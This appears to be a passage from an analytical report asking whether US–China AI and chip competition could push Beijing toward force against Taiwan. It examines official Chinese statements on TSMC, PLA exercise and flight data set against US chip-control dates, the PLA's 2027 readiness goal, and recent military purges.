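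Other spokespeople made the same accusation whenever TSMC's American plans grew:

- **22 July.** Asked about a further $100 billion for Arizona, Zhang Han said that the DPP had sold out the industry for political gain and was hollowing out Taiwan's economy, according to 钛媒体's *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元*.
- **21 October.** Trump had boasted at a campaign event about a telephone call with TSMC's chairman. Zhang answered with a proverb about a son who sells the family's land without a pang, as the news site Guancha reported in *特朗普透露与魏哲家通话* (2026).
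- **2 December.** Zhu Fenglian was asked about a reported $22.6 billion TSMC plant in Texas. She warned that if this "blood-letting" continued, the loss of advanced production would be a further step towards an empty industry, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”，牺牲台产业利益* (2026). She called the DPP a cash machine for the revival of American manufacturing.

In these answers, Chinese officials cast the Taiwanese as the victims. In October, Zhang described the chip industry as a shared asset of "Taiwan compatriots", built by generations of the island's businesspeople and researchers. Zhang did not say it belonged to the whole Chinese nation, which would have been the natural claim for an official preparing the public for a seizure.

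Beijing's complaints about TSMC's plants moving to Arizona are weak evidence of whether it wants the plants for itself. A government that secretly wanted them would also object to the move, and would have good reason to present its objection as concern for Taiwanese jobs. The complaints could also be ordinary politics, since they give Taiwanese voters who worry about the chip industry a reason to blame the DPP.

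The office's other theme is that attempts to contain China will fail. On 4 November a reporter asked about Taipei's plans to tighten controls on high-tech goods, including advanced chips. Zhu replied that attempts to contain and blockade China's development "have never been and will never be able to halt progress", according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). The news agency supported her with statistics. China's computing power for AI had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, up 146 percent in a year. (One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second.)

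Beijing can also hurt TSMC without using force, because chipmaking needs rare earths and China restricts their export. In late October, reports circulated that TSMC had asked its suppliers to look for alternatives to mainland rare earths. Chen denied the reports, insisted that China's rules were meant to "regulate exports", not ban them, and blamed the risks to the chip supply chain on those who suppress Chinese technology companies (Global Times, *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*, 2026). He made no threat against TSMC and invited Taiwanese industry to cooperate.

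The office makes threats on other subjects, so its mild treatment of chips is not just its usual manner. On the same day as his "token of allegiance" remark, Chen warned that separatists' acts of splitting the nation would be "firmly punished", according to Global Times. He was defending a new Chinese law on ethnic unity.

### How chips could become a ground for force

The statements do contain claims that could be combined into an argument for war. In June and July, Chen said the DPP trades chip policy for American support for independence. Independence is the main ground for force in Article 8. In December, Zhu called the DPP a pawn in "using Taiwan to contain China". The white paper uses the same phrase to describe what external forces do, and Beijing reserves the right to use force against their interference. The white paper also presents unification as the only way to defeat attempts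 to contain China.

An official who wanted to justify a war over chips could combine these claims. The argument would be that chip controls are containment, and that when Taiwan helps enforce them, the United States is using Taiwan to contain China. That would count as interference by an external force, which Beijing may answer with force. No spokesperson drew that final conclusion in any of the seven statements. If one did, it would be much more significant than another complaint about Arizona, because it would change Beijing's position.

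Officials' main concern in the existing statements, however, is Taiwanese independence. In June, Chen complained that the DPP would cut off chips to win support for secession. He did not say that China needed the chips so badly that it might have to fight for them, and both he and Zhu insisted that China was advancing without them.

### Calls to seize TSMC

The main counterexample comes from outside official government statements. In May 2022 the economist Chen Wenling publicly argued that Beijing should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China. Domino Theory identifies her as a former chief economist at an influential think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, and interprets her remarks as treating the chip plants as "military objectives".

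That is a fair reading of her proposal, and her background makes it harder to dismiss than an anonymous nationalist's post. But the Anti-Secession Law gives the decision to use force to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, not to economists at think tanks.

Her advice was conditional on China facing sanctions like the sweeping ones the West had imposed on Moscow after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, three months before she spoke. If China faced such sanctions because it had already attacked Taiwan, seizing TSMC would be one step in a war that had begun for other reasons. If the West imposed them in peacetime, perhaps to hold back Chinese technology, following her advice would turn an economic dispute into a war. Only in the second case would AI competition be a reason for Beijing to attack.

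Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips for four years, and Beijing has not acted on Chen Wenling's advice to seize TSMC. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to sanctions like those on Russia, because export controls are much milder. The 2022 white paper, Xi's statements and the Taiwan Affairs Office's answers of 2026 contain no call to seize TSMC. That does not prove that officials reject the idea, but Chen's proposal cannot be treated as Chinese policy.

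The other Chinese scholars who have linked chips to Taiwan, such as Jin Canrong, were discussing what Beijing could do with the industry once it held the island. That doesn't make the industry a reason to attack, because a government can plan to use something it would never have fought for.

### What the silence is worth

Official Chinese texts list independence and foreign interference as reasons for using force, and don't mention chips or AI. The more likely Beijing would be to hide a motive involving chips or AI, the less this omission counts as evidence against one.

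Silence from Beijing about a motive for war connected with AI would be strong evidence against that motive only if a government that had it would probably mention it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Beijing has the motive, and that a government without it would never mention one. Silence should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent if a government with the motive would keep quiet nine times out of ten, and to about 11 percent if it would keep quiet half the time.

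Chinese officials would be very unlikely to reveal a plan to capture TSMC. Doing so would give Taiwan and the United States a reason to move the plants faster or prepare to disable them. It would also undermine Beijing's claim that unification is a family matter, in which the Taiwanese would keep their property. Officials would be just as secretive about a plan to attack before the Americans pulled too far ahead in AI, since announcing it would give away the surprise and admit that the chip controls were working. Their public silence is therefore almost no evidence for or against either plan.

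Beijing might want to deter Washington from tightening chip controls by threatening to make Taiwan less safe each time it did so. Such a threat would work only if Washington knew about it. Beijing publicly states the red lines it wants others to respect, and chip controls are not among them. This is reasonably good evidence that China is not currently using the danger of war over Taiwan to bargain over AI.

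Beijing could still have made a threat over chips in private. According to Gan and Jiang, China privately asked the Trump administration in 2025 to declare that it "opposes" Taiwan's independence, and a person familiar with the matter disclosed the request at the time. A private threat over chips might well have leaked too, though nobody can be sure.

Officials may also overstate the old reasons for war in public, as well as hide new ones. One stated purpose of the white paper is "to demonstrate the resolve of the CPC and the Chinese people" (the CPC is the Communist Party). Beijing wanted readers in Taipei and Washington to believe that China would fight over independence, and a government that was privately unsure would have published much the same words.

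Zhu's assurance that containment will fail has the same problem. China's leaders would want their spokesperson to give it whether they were confident or alarmed about the country's progress in AI, because it helps persuade Washington that the controls are pointless and the Chinese public that the government is coping. We therefore can't tell from it whether the controls worry Xi.

The location of Beijing's military exercises around Taiwan cannot show whether the motive is chips or sovereignty. Domino Theory argues that analysts should look past the reasons Beijing gives for the exercises, since "whatever the stated motivation, each exercise encircles the same fabs". The exercises do encircle the chip plants, but so would any force that surrounded Taiwan, and they would cover the same stretch of coast even if Taiwan made no chips.

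Chinese economic policy is a better check on the official statements. Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a proposed ban on foreign foundries, which is evidence against a plan to capture TSMC's plants and use them. The proposal is much weaker evidence against a plan for war, because a government that expected a war to shut TSMC down would also want its companies to stop depending on foreign foundries beforehand.

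### What private speeches and military writings could add

Chinese leaders also speak to closed meetings of Party officials and military commanders, where they have less need to impress Taipei or Washington and more need to say what they want done. Xi's order for the PLA to have its options ready by 2027, for example, became known abroad through American intelligence and appears in none of the public documents described above.

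If Xi told commanders in a closed speech that the AI race affected the timing of unification, or told them to ignore it, that would be far stronger evidence than anything the Taiwan Affairs Office has said. But leaders also tailor what they say to internal audiences. Xi might exaggerate the American threat to make officials work harder on chips, and the Party edits the speeches it later releases.

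Chinese military writings are also weak evidence of what Beijing's leaders think. Officers who publish on strategy may be arguing for their own service's budget, and outsiders rarely know whether anyone senior agrees with them. A general article on how AI could help the PLA find targets or direct drones would reveal little about Beijing's plans for Taiwan, because every modern army is interested in those uses.

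Details about targets and timing would be more useful. Instructions to keep TSMC's plants intact and prevent its engineers from leaving would suggest that Beijing hoped to run the plants, while a plan to cut off the plants' power early in a campaign would suggest that it was willing to lose them. The clearest sign of a link between AI competition and Beijing's decisions on Taiwan would be an assessment in which the PLA treated the American lead in AI as a reason to attack by a particular date.

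## Does Chinese military pressure follow Taiwanese politics or US AI policy?

PLA aircraft fly near Taiwan on most days, and Taiwan's defence ministry has published daily counts of them since September 2020. The dates of US decisions on chips are also public. If Beijing uses military pressure to respond to US AI policy, flights and exercises should increase after those dates. The main alternative explanation is that Beijing responds to Taiwanese politics.

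### What Beijing watches in Taipei

Taiwan's ruling party affects how likely Beijing thinks negotiated unification is. Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT, president from 2008 to 2016, signed trade agreements with the mainland and met Xi in Singapore. Beijing cut off official contact after Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP succeeded him, because she would not agree that Taiwan and the mainland belong to one China. It calls her successor, Lai, a separatist.

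Beijing reacts to the party of Taiwan's president, but also to what presidents say about sovereignty and to foreign politicians who treat them as the leaders of a country. The 1995–96 crisis, for example, centred on Lee Teng-hui, who led the KMT.

Public opinion has moved away from Beijing under both parties. National Chengchi University's Election Study Center has asked people in Taiwan about their identity since 1992, when about a quarter called themselves Chinese and fewer than a fifth called themselves only Taiwanese. In recent years, more than 60 percent have said they are only Taiwanese, and under 3 percent only Chinese. Most people want to keep the present arrangement, and about 1 percent want unification as soon as possible. This gives Beijing less hope of a voluntary union, but the change took decades, so it can't explain why pressure rises in a particular month, as an election or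 speech could.

On 28 November 2026, voters chose 22 mayors and county magistrates. The KMT won 11 races and the DPP won 10, twice as many as it won in 2022. The DPP led the total vote by 48.0 percent to 46.9, with court recounts due in two very close races (Sondagio, *Taiwan local elections 2026 results*, 2026). It last won the island-wide local vote in 2014 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities*, 2026). The KMT held Taipei against Puma Shen, a DPP candidate known for organising civil-defence courses. Beijing had sanctioned Shen and opened an investigation into his activities (Wu, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, 2026).

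David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026), warns against treating the elections as a referendum on China, since local issues largely decided them. He thinks the KMT did well enough to keep Beijing from panicking. He expects Lai to run again in 2028 and, until then, neither to seek a breakthrough with Beijing nor to antagonise it. The KMT's most likely presidential candidate is Lu Shiow-yen, whose chosen successor has just lost the Taichung race. The party also needs a deal with the smaller Taiwan People's Party to avoid splitting the opposition vote.

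If Lai wins in 2028, the DPP will have held the presidency for 16 years by the end of that term. Beijing might then decide that no Taiwanese election will ever produce a government willing to negotiate. That conclusion could support the loosest of its legal grounds for using force, which is that peaceful unification has become impossible. A KMT candidate with a real chance of winning would give Beijing a reason to wait for the result. Chinese leaders could reason either way without considering AI.

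AI may still affect the election. Sacks reports that Lai's approval rating is above 50 percent and that forecasters expect Taiwan's economy to grow by more than 13 percent, its fastest rate in nearly half a century. Much of that growth comes from selling AI hardware. An AI boom that helped keep the DPP in power could harden Beijing's attitude even if no Chinese leader saw Taiwan as part of an AI race.

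### The exercises and their triggers

The crisis of 1995–96 began when Washington let Lee Teng-hui visit Cornell University. Beijing saw the trip as a step towards recognising Taiwan as a state. The PLA test-fired missiles into the sea north of the island in July 1995. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired more towards waters off the island's two main ports. President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Lee won the election with 54 percent of the vote.

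The table lists the large exercises since 2022. The last column gives the most recent major US decision on AI chips before each one.

| Exercise | Scale | Trigger that Beijing named | Latest major chip decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, 4–10 August 2022 | 11 ballistic missiles; 446 flights in the month | Visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House | None |
| Joint Sword, 8–10 April 2023 | 91 aircraft on the busiest day | President Tsai's meeting in California with Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy | Six months earlier |
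| Unnamed, 19 August 2023 | More than 40 aircraft | Stopovers in the United States by Lai, then vice-president | Ten months earlier |
| Joint Sword-2024A, 23–24 May 2024 | 62 aircraft on the busiest day | Lai's inauguration speech | Seven months earlier |
| Joint Sword-2024B, 14 October 2024 | 153 aircraft | Lai's National Day speech | Twelve months earlier |
| Unnamed, 9–11 December 2024 | About 90 ships | None officially | One week earlier |
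| Strait Thunder-2025A, 1–2 April 2025 | 76 aircraft on the busiest day | Lai's "separatism", after he called China a "foreign hostile force" | Four months earlier |
| Justice Mission-2025, 29–30 December 2025 | 130 aircraft on the busiest day | "Separatists" and "external interference", after a large US arms package | Three weeks earlier, a loosening |

The PLA has been quieter in 2026. Connell (2026) notes in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* that Lai's National Day speech on 10 October drew four official replies and no named exercise. His 2024 National Day speech had set off Joint Sword-2024B. Beijing may use political events in Taipei as occasions for large drills, but it doesn't always do so.

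Beijing also partly chooses which events to treat as triggers. The PLA must plan large exercises well in advance, and it could not have planned Joint Sword-2024A in the three days between Lai's inauguration and the start of the exercise. It may have wanted the practice anyway and waited for a good excuse. The named trigger is therefore better evidence of why the PLA held an exercise when it did than of why it wanted one.

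### The dates of the chip decisions

Washington imposed its first broad export controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. On 2 December 2024 it extended them to the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted about 140 more companies. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but reversed that decision in July. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and the formal rule followed in January 2026.

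Of the US decisions to tighten chip controls, only the one in December 2024 was soon followed by a large Chinese exercise. There were none in the five months after the decisions of October 2022, October 2023 or April 2025. The Justice Mission exercise came three weeks after Trump agreed to let China have better chips. If Beijing used exercises to punish chip controls, they would be more likely to come after the US tightened controls than after it loosened them.

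A large PLA exercise came in the month after one of the four tightenings, which is about what chance would produce. The PLA held a large exercise in seven of the 49 months from October 2022 to October 2026, or one month in seven. If the exercises had nothing to do with chips, there would still be a chance of 1 − (6/7)⁴, or about 46 percent, of an exercise in the month after at least one of the four tightenings.

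Counting smaller US measures would produce more matches, but there have been so many that an analyst can find one near almost any exercise. For example, President Biden restricted American investment in Chinese chips and AI ten days before the drills of August 2023, and Washington blacklisted dozens of Chinese technology companies a week before Strait Thunder. Taiwan's political calendar is a fairer test, because Taiwan had fixed the dates of Lai's inauguration and National Day long beforehand. In 2024 the PLA held a large exercise within four days of each.

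Beijing has responded to US chip controls mostly with economic measures. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In October 2023, three days after new controls, it announced that exports of graphite, which battery makers need, would require permits. In December 2024, the day after further controls, it banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. These responses suggest that Chinese officials treat chip controls as a trade dispute with Washington, and Beijing has a separate set of penalties for Taipei.

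### What the flight counts show

Large exercises are rare, so routine flights offer a more sensitive test. Taiwan's defence ministry reports how many PLA aircraft it detects, how many cross the strait's unofficial median line, and how many enter the island's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). Taiwan asks aircraft in the ADIZ to identify themselves, and the zone extends far beyond Taiwan's airspace.

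The two biggest changes in these counts followed political events. Kadidal (2023) dates the PLA's sustained campaign of median-line crossings to August 2022, the month of Pelosi's visit and two months before the first broad chip controls. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* dates the second change to May 2024, when Lai took office. From then until December 2025, PLA aircraft made an average of 319 incursions a month, 129 percent more than the monthly average between January 2022 and April 2024.

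The first two rounds of chip controls came between those dates, when flights were not increasing. FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) divides the four years from September 2020 into five phases. An average of 2.56 aircraft a day entered the ADIZ in the first phase, which ended in July 2022. The average was 6.06, 5.17 and 3.51 in the next three phases and 11.63 in the last. If the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 provoked Beijing into sending more aircraft, the effect was too small to stop the average from falling across the middle three phases.

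January 2025 seems to fit a chip explanation better. In *Less Politics, More Military*, Tang (2025) counts 248 median-line crossings that month, compared with 72 in January 2024. Lai had kept a low profile and Beijing was reopening some tourism to Taiwan, so Tang rules out a political trigger and concludes that the PLA was training harder. But Washington had tightened chip controls in December, and on 13 January the Biden administration announced a rule limiting AI chip exports worldwide.

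Crossing counts from earlier months weaken that explanation. Tang calls January's 248 crossings an all-time high, but that was a record only for a January. Connell's figures show 320 crossings in September 2024 and 366 in October, before the December controls, so January, after the controls, had fewer crossings than either month.

The H20 ban of April 2025 had no visible effect either. Connell and colleagues count 431 flights in March, 546 in April and 458 in May, but about 135 of the April flights were part of the Strait Thunder exercise, which took place before the ban. Flights did not fall after Washington lifted the ban in July, and the PLA flew 555 times in August. Lai wasn't travelling that summer. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu 2026) recounts reports that Lai had dropped a trip because the Trump administration would not approve stops in New York and Dallas. Taipei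 denies the reports. The PLA was therefore flying a great deal without an obvious provocation from either Taiwanese politics or US AI policy.

The best numerical case for a link to US AI policy comes from 2026, the first year of the looser policy on the H200. Connell counts 2,264 flights in the first ten months, about half as many as in the same months of 2025. Monthly totals fell from 270 in January to 190 in February and 173 in March, just after the new rule. A supporter of chip sales could argue that the looser policy reduced Chinese military pressure.

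The later months make that hard to believe. Flights returned to 274 in May, while the rule was still in force, and have gone up and down since. The decline from 2025 also began too early for the rule to explain it, because October 2025 was already that year's lowest month, with 318 flights. Connell's team prefers a simpler explanation for the lull in March: the Lunar New Year holiday and the annual session of China's legislature. They think the January dismissal of two of the PLA's most senior commanders fits the evidence less well.

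Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing seems to affect flights. Connell reports no aircraft on 14 and 15 May, the two days of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, and only 15 flights in the five days from 24 September, during and just after Xi's visit to Washington. Looser chip rules could reduce pressure on Taiwan indirectly, by improving relations between the two governments. But Washington also held back arms for Taiwan in 2026, and nobody can tell from monthly totals which concession mattered to Beijing, if either did.

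China flew less but kept up its pressure at sea. In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese government vessels, mostly coast guard ships, entered Taiwan-patrolled waters 66 times. From June, the coast guard kept ships on patrol east of the island, where they could obstruct help arriving from the Pacific. Beijing announced the first of those patrols as a response to Japan and the Philippines.

### What predicts the flights?

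*A Study on the Correlation Between U.S. Arms Sales to Taiwan* (Liang, 2024) is the most direct statistical study. It tested whether the monthly number of PLA flights from September 2020 to June 2023 depended on cross-strait trade, US arms sales, US bills supporting Taiwan, or visits by US politicians and officials.

Of visits, arms sales and bills, only visits had a statistically significant effect of their own. Their coefficient was about 69 flights a month, roughly two and a half times its standard error. The coefficients for arms sales and bills were about 21 each, with standard errors around twice as large. Liang's model also lets the effect of a visit vary with Taiwan's dependence on trade with China, so the figure of 69 is not a reliable forecast.

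The result also depends on only six visits, spread over five months, including August 2022, the month with the most flights. Liang's list leaves out many others. The Diplomat's *Since the Pelosi Visit, China Has Created a New Normal* (2023) counts nine more congressional delegations in the following year and describes the PLA's reactions to them as much less threatening than its reaction to Pelosi. Liang may therefore have mostly measured the effect of Pelosi's visit.

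Liang also compares the years 2020 to 2023 and concludes that arms sales are a necessary condition for conflict. But by Liang's coding, Washington sold arms to Taiwan in all four years, including 2020, which Liang classes as calm, so the comparison can't show whether conflict would have occurred without them. The Diplomat (2022) looked at 11 arms sales and found no correlation with PLA flights before July 2022, when the PLA first sent aircraft in response to a sale.

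Liang did not include chip policy. Adding it would not have helped much, because only one major chip decision, in October 2022, fell within the study's period. A proper test would need the counts up to 2026 and controls for weather, holidays and summits. Typhoons, for example, kept Chinese military aircraft away from Taiwan for four days in October 2026.

### August 2022: Pelosi and the CHIPS Act

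On 28 July 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $52 billion to support chipmaking in the United States. Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August, and Beijing announced its drills that night. President Biden signed the act on 9 August, while the drills were still under way. Domino Theory argues that 2022 was the year when AI, chips and Taiwan's security became inseparable, and points out that Pelosi discussed chips with TSMC's chairman in Taipei. The article accepts that the events of that summer did not necessarily cause one another.

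Beijing's choice of targets suggests that it was responding to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan rather than to the CHIPS Act. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, after Pelosi left, the PLA fired missiles over Taiwan and practised a blockade, while the government imposed sanctions on Pelosi and members of her family and banned imports of more than 100 Taiwanese goods. The bans fell mainly on food, and Chinese factories kept buying Taiwanese chips. Chinese officials had also threatened for weeks to respond if Pelosi went. They disliked the CHIPS Act, but had not threatened military action if it passed.

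The PLA held no large exercise when the US imposed export controls in October 2022, although the controls did far more damage to China's AI industry than American subsidies could. No senior American politician was visiting Taipei at the time. Xi had a reason to avoid a crisis because the Party Congress was about to open, but it closed on 22 October, and the next large exercise did not come until April 2023, after Tsai met McCarthy.

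Later visits are harder to classify. The governors of Indiana and Arizona came to Taiwan that August, partly to seek chip investment, and The Diplomat reports that PLA aircraft crossed the median line in response. PLA aircraft also crossed the line in response to a visit by the governor of Virginia. Beijing could have been objecting to the chip deals, but it objects to visits by American politicians whatever they come to discuss.

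### December 2024: chip controls and Lai's stopovers

Lai stopped in Hawaii on 30 November 2024 on his way to Taiwan's allies in the Pacific. Beijing had warned against the trip, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 5, 2024* (2024). Washington tightened its chip controls on 2 December. Lai then stopped in Guam, where he spoke to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House, and flew home on 6 December. Within days China had about 90 navy and coast guard ships at sea between southern Japan and the South China Sea. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 12, 2024* (2024) calls this China's largest maritime operation since the crisis of 1996 and describes it as practice for keeping foreign forces away from Taiwan.

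Beijing neither named the exercise nor announced it. Asked about it on 11 December, Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office did not mention it directly but said China must punish "provocations" such as Lai's stopovers, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, December 20, 2024* (2024). In condemning the trip earlier, the foreign ministry had called Taiwan the "first red line" in relations with Washington, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. China's defence ministry did not comment until 13 December. The Diplomat's *PLA Maneuvers Near Taiwan in December* (2025) says it is hard to tell whether Lai's trip was the main reason for the exercise.

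American officials did not think the Chinese exercise was a response to Lai's stopovers. One told the Financial Times that the Chinese "made a choice not to execute a pressure campaign" over the stopovers, perhaps because Lai had kept them low-key, and called the activity a routine large regional exercise (Taipei Times, 2024). The Diplomat's *China Launches New Military Drills Around Taiwan Following Lai’s First Overseas Trip* (2024) reports that the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy, took the same view. Washington had some interest in playing down the effects of a trip it had allowed. Taiwan's defence ministry was more alarmed and saw the exercise as a rehearsal for a full blockade.

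The chip controls are the least convincing of the possible causes. A deployment of ninety ships takes weeks to prepare, and the exercise came only seven days after the controls. This timing is not conclusive, because newspapers had predicted the controls in November and the PLA could have started preparing then, but Lai's trip was also known in advance. Beijing had already retaliated for the controls with its ban on metals. The Americans described the exercise as routine, which suggests that Beijing had not told them it was a second punishment.

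Training probably explains much of the military pressure. Ma and Tang (2025), in *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan's Airspace 2024*, argue that the rise in flights during 2024 was "not solely aimed at" Lai and reflected broader changes in how the PLA trains. If so, politics in Taipei can speed up or slow down the training programme behind the flights and the December fleet, but didn't create it.

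### From exercises to war

The record is good evidence that Beijing does not use military pressure to punish American chip policy. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI could lead to a war, because a leader would order an exercise and an invasion for different reasons. An exercise frightens Taiwanese voters, warns Washington and gives the PLA practice, but it would not get China any chips or slow down American AI companies. A Chinese government that feared losing the AI race would have no particular reason to hold exercises after each new US chip control, and might do nothing visible until it attacked.

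China held military exercises in response to Pelosi's visit and Lai's speeches, but did not go to war. The exercises show what Beijing considers worth protesting, but not what would lead it to go to war.

More data will come slowly, and some of it will be hard to use. In November 2026, chip rules tightened, Trump and Xi met, and Taiwan held local elections. If the PLA flew more or less than usual around the end of that month, any of the three could be the cause.

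## How far does military readiness decide, and what does AI add to it?

Whatever a Chinese leader's reasons for deciding to take Taiwan, the PLA would have to be ready to do it. AI could make the PLA better at fighting, so it matters here in a more practical way than in the arguments about chip plants.

### What a blockade and an invasion would require

The fullest public account of the PLA's readiness is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), which mostly covers 2024. It describes four ways China might use force: bombarding Taiwan, blockading it, landing an army on it, or using cyberattacks and limited strikes to frighten Taipei into negotiating.

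To blockade Taiwan, the PLA would have to keep ships and aircraft from reaching the island for weeks or months. It would need enough warships to take turns at sea, fuel and repairs for them, and protection against submarines. It would not need to land an army on the main island, and it has practised much of what a blockade requires. In October 2024 it sent an aircraft carrier group east of Taiwan in a simulated blockade. The main risk for Beijing is that Taiwan's government might refuse to give in, which would force China to either escalate or back down.

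An invasion could settle the matter, but it is far harder. The PLA would first have to control the air and sea around Taiwan, then break through the shore defences, then land troops and supplies faster than the defenders could destroy them. The Pentagon thinks China almost certainly lacks the ships and aircraft to carry a large assault force across the strait, and sees no sign that the navy is greatly expanding its fleet of landing ships. The PLA trains with civilian vehicle ferries, perhaps to make up the shortfall. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, attaches more importance to new ships such as the *Sichuan*, a large amphibious assault ship that should join the fleet in 2027.

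Any of these operations could bring in the United States. The Pentagon estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, and that enough of them could seriously disrupt American forces. The PLA's chances also depend on how well armed its opponents are, so they can improve even if the PLA does not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has run down its weapons stocks so far that it can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan.

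"Peace disease" is a Chinese expression for the bad habits of an army that hasn't fought for a long time, and China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) looked for the PLA's weaknesses, partly by interviewing military personnel from the United States, Taiwan and other countries who had encountered it. They call submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", which matters a great deal because an invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water. They also doubt that the PLA's services could fight well together, or that it could quickly find and hit targets it had not planned for. Each unit has a political commissar as well as a military commander, and the two might disagree during a battle.

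Jones and colleagues wanted to correct what they see as an overemphasis on Chinese strengths, so their list is deliberately one-sided. They accept that the PLA has improved in almost every area and that American forces would also struggle in a war between major powers.

Readiness should matter most for a war that Beijing chose to start. If Taiwan formally declared independence, Chinese leaders might fight despite bad odds.

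### What the 2027 goal is

The PLA's leadership set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019, at an expanded meeting of the Central Military Commission, and the Party announced it in October 2020. The target date is the PLA's centenary, 1 August 2027. The public wording is a vague call for faster modernisation of the PLA's weapons, organisation, personnel and military theory, and Beijing has not published the most important requirements.

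According to the Pentagon, the PLA links the goal to three capabilities: the ability to win a war at an acceptable cost, probably over Taiwan and with the Americans involved; enough nuclear and other strategic weapons to limit American intervention; and the ability to discourage other countries from joining in or exploiting the war. The Pentagon concludes that, by the end of 2027, Beijing expects to be able to "fight and win" a war over Taiwan, but it also reports that Chinese leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could seize the island while holding off the Americans.

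American officials began to treat this target more like a forecast. Fox News recounts that in 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Pacific, warned that China might move on Taiwan within six years, a period that became known as the "Davidson window". His reasoning was partly political. McKinney and Harris (2024) quote him in *Deterrence Gap* as saying that force would become more likely because of Xi's possible "transition in 2027", when Xi's third term as Party leader ends and he might need support for another.

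William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so. Many people overlooked that qualification. In 2024 Davidson's successor, Admiral John Aquilino, also referred to a "directive to be ready" in testimony. Collins and Erickson quote that testimony in their case for stronger deterrence.

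The order to be ready still matters because it gives Xi a military option that earlier leaders lacked, and he may be more tempted to use force if he has a capable army. But the deadline applies to the PLA's preparations, and Xi can choose not to act when it arrives. The PLA also has modernisation goals for 2035 and 2049, so China doesn't have to attack before its forces become outdated.

### The latest American assessment

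American intelligence agencies judge that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification, according to the latest annual threat assessment, published in March by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026). They expect Beijing to spend 2026 creating the conditions for unification "short of conflict". They add that Chinese officials know an invasion would be extremely difficult and could well fail, especially if the United States intervened.

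The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) points out that the assessment contradicts the popular interpretation of what Burns said. Burns's actual statement is consistent with the assessment, because Xi can order the PLA to be ready by 2027 without planning an invasion. Ma and Hiciano's *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* therefore goes too far when it reports that the assessment contradicts the idea of such an order. The same assessment also describes the PLA as making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need.

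The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China specialists consider the agencies' conclusion faulty. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version of the assessment did not explain its reasoning, and that it came out as Trump was taking a more conciliatory line towards China. The Prospect Foundation objects that the assessment covers only an invasion, so it gives little reassurance about a blockade. The word "currently" also limits the assessment, because a leader can change his plans. The assessment is good evidence that Beijing was not preparing an invasion for 2027, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

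The agencies also write that before using force, Beijing would consider PLA readiness, Taiwan's actions and politics, and whether the United States would intervene. They don't list AI, but they give these three only as examples of "a variety of factors". They come closest to AI competition when they write that China threatens force partly to counter what it sees as an American attempt to use Taiwan "to undermine China's rise". Chip controls could fall under that description, but the assessment doesn't mention them there.

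ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives the Senate testimony of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director. She said that China aims to overtake the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030 and is developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force "if necessary". She made these points in separate parts of her statement and did not connect them.

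### What the purges have done

Xi has removed many of the officers who would have had to plan and lead a war. In November 2024 Beijing suspended and began investigating Miao Hua, who oversaw loyalty and promotions in the PLA. He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, disappeared from public view in March 2025. The Party expelled both men that October, together with Lin Xiangyang, who had led the Eastern Theatre Command, the headquarters responsible for Taiwan. In January 2026 Beijing announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli.

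The Pentagon's report, which covers the purges only to May 2025, had already found removals in every theatre command. The Pentagon expects short-term disruption but thinks the PLA could improve if the purges reduce corruption. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) sums up the findings as "simultaneous disruption and progress". Jones and colleagues are more doubtful about the long term, because Xi may be choosing replacements for loyalty rather than ability to fight.

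Corruption also makes it harder for Xi to know how ready the PLA is. The Pentagon blames corruption for faulty lids on missile silos and possibly for the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. Jones and colleagues describe falsified training certificates and made-up maintenance records. Before he was purged, He Weidong had complained about false reports to the commission.

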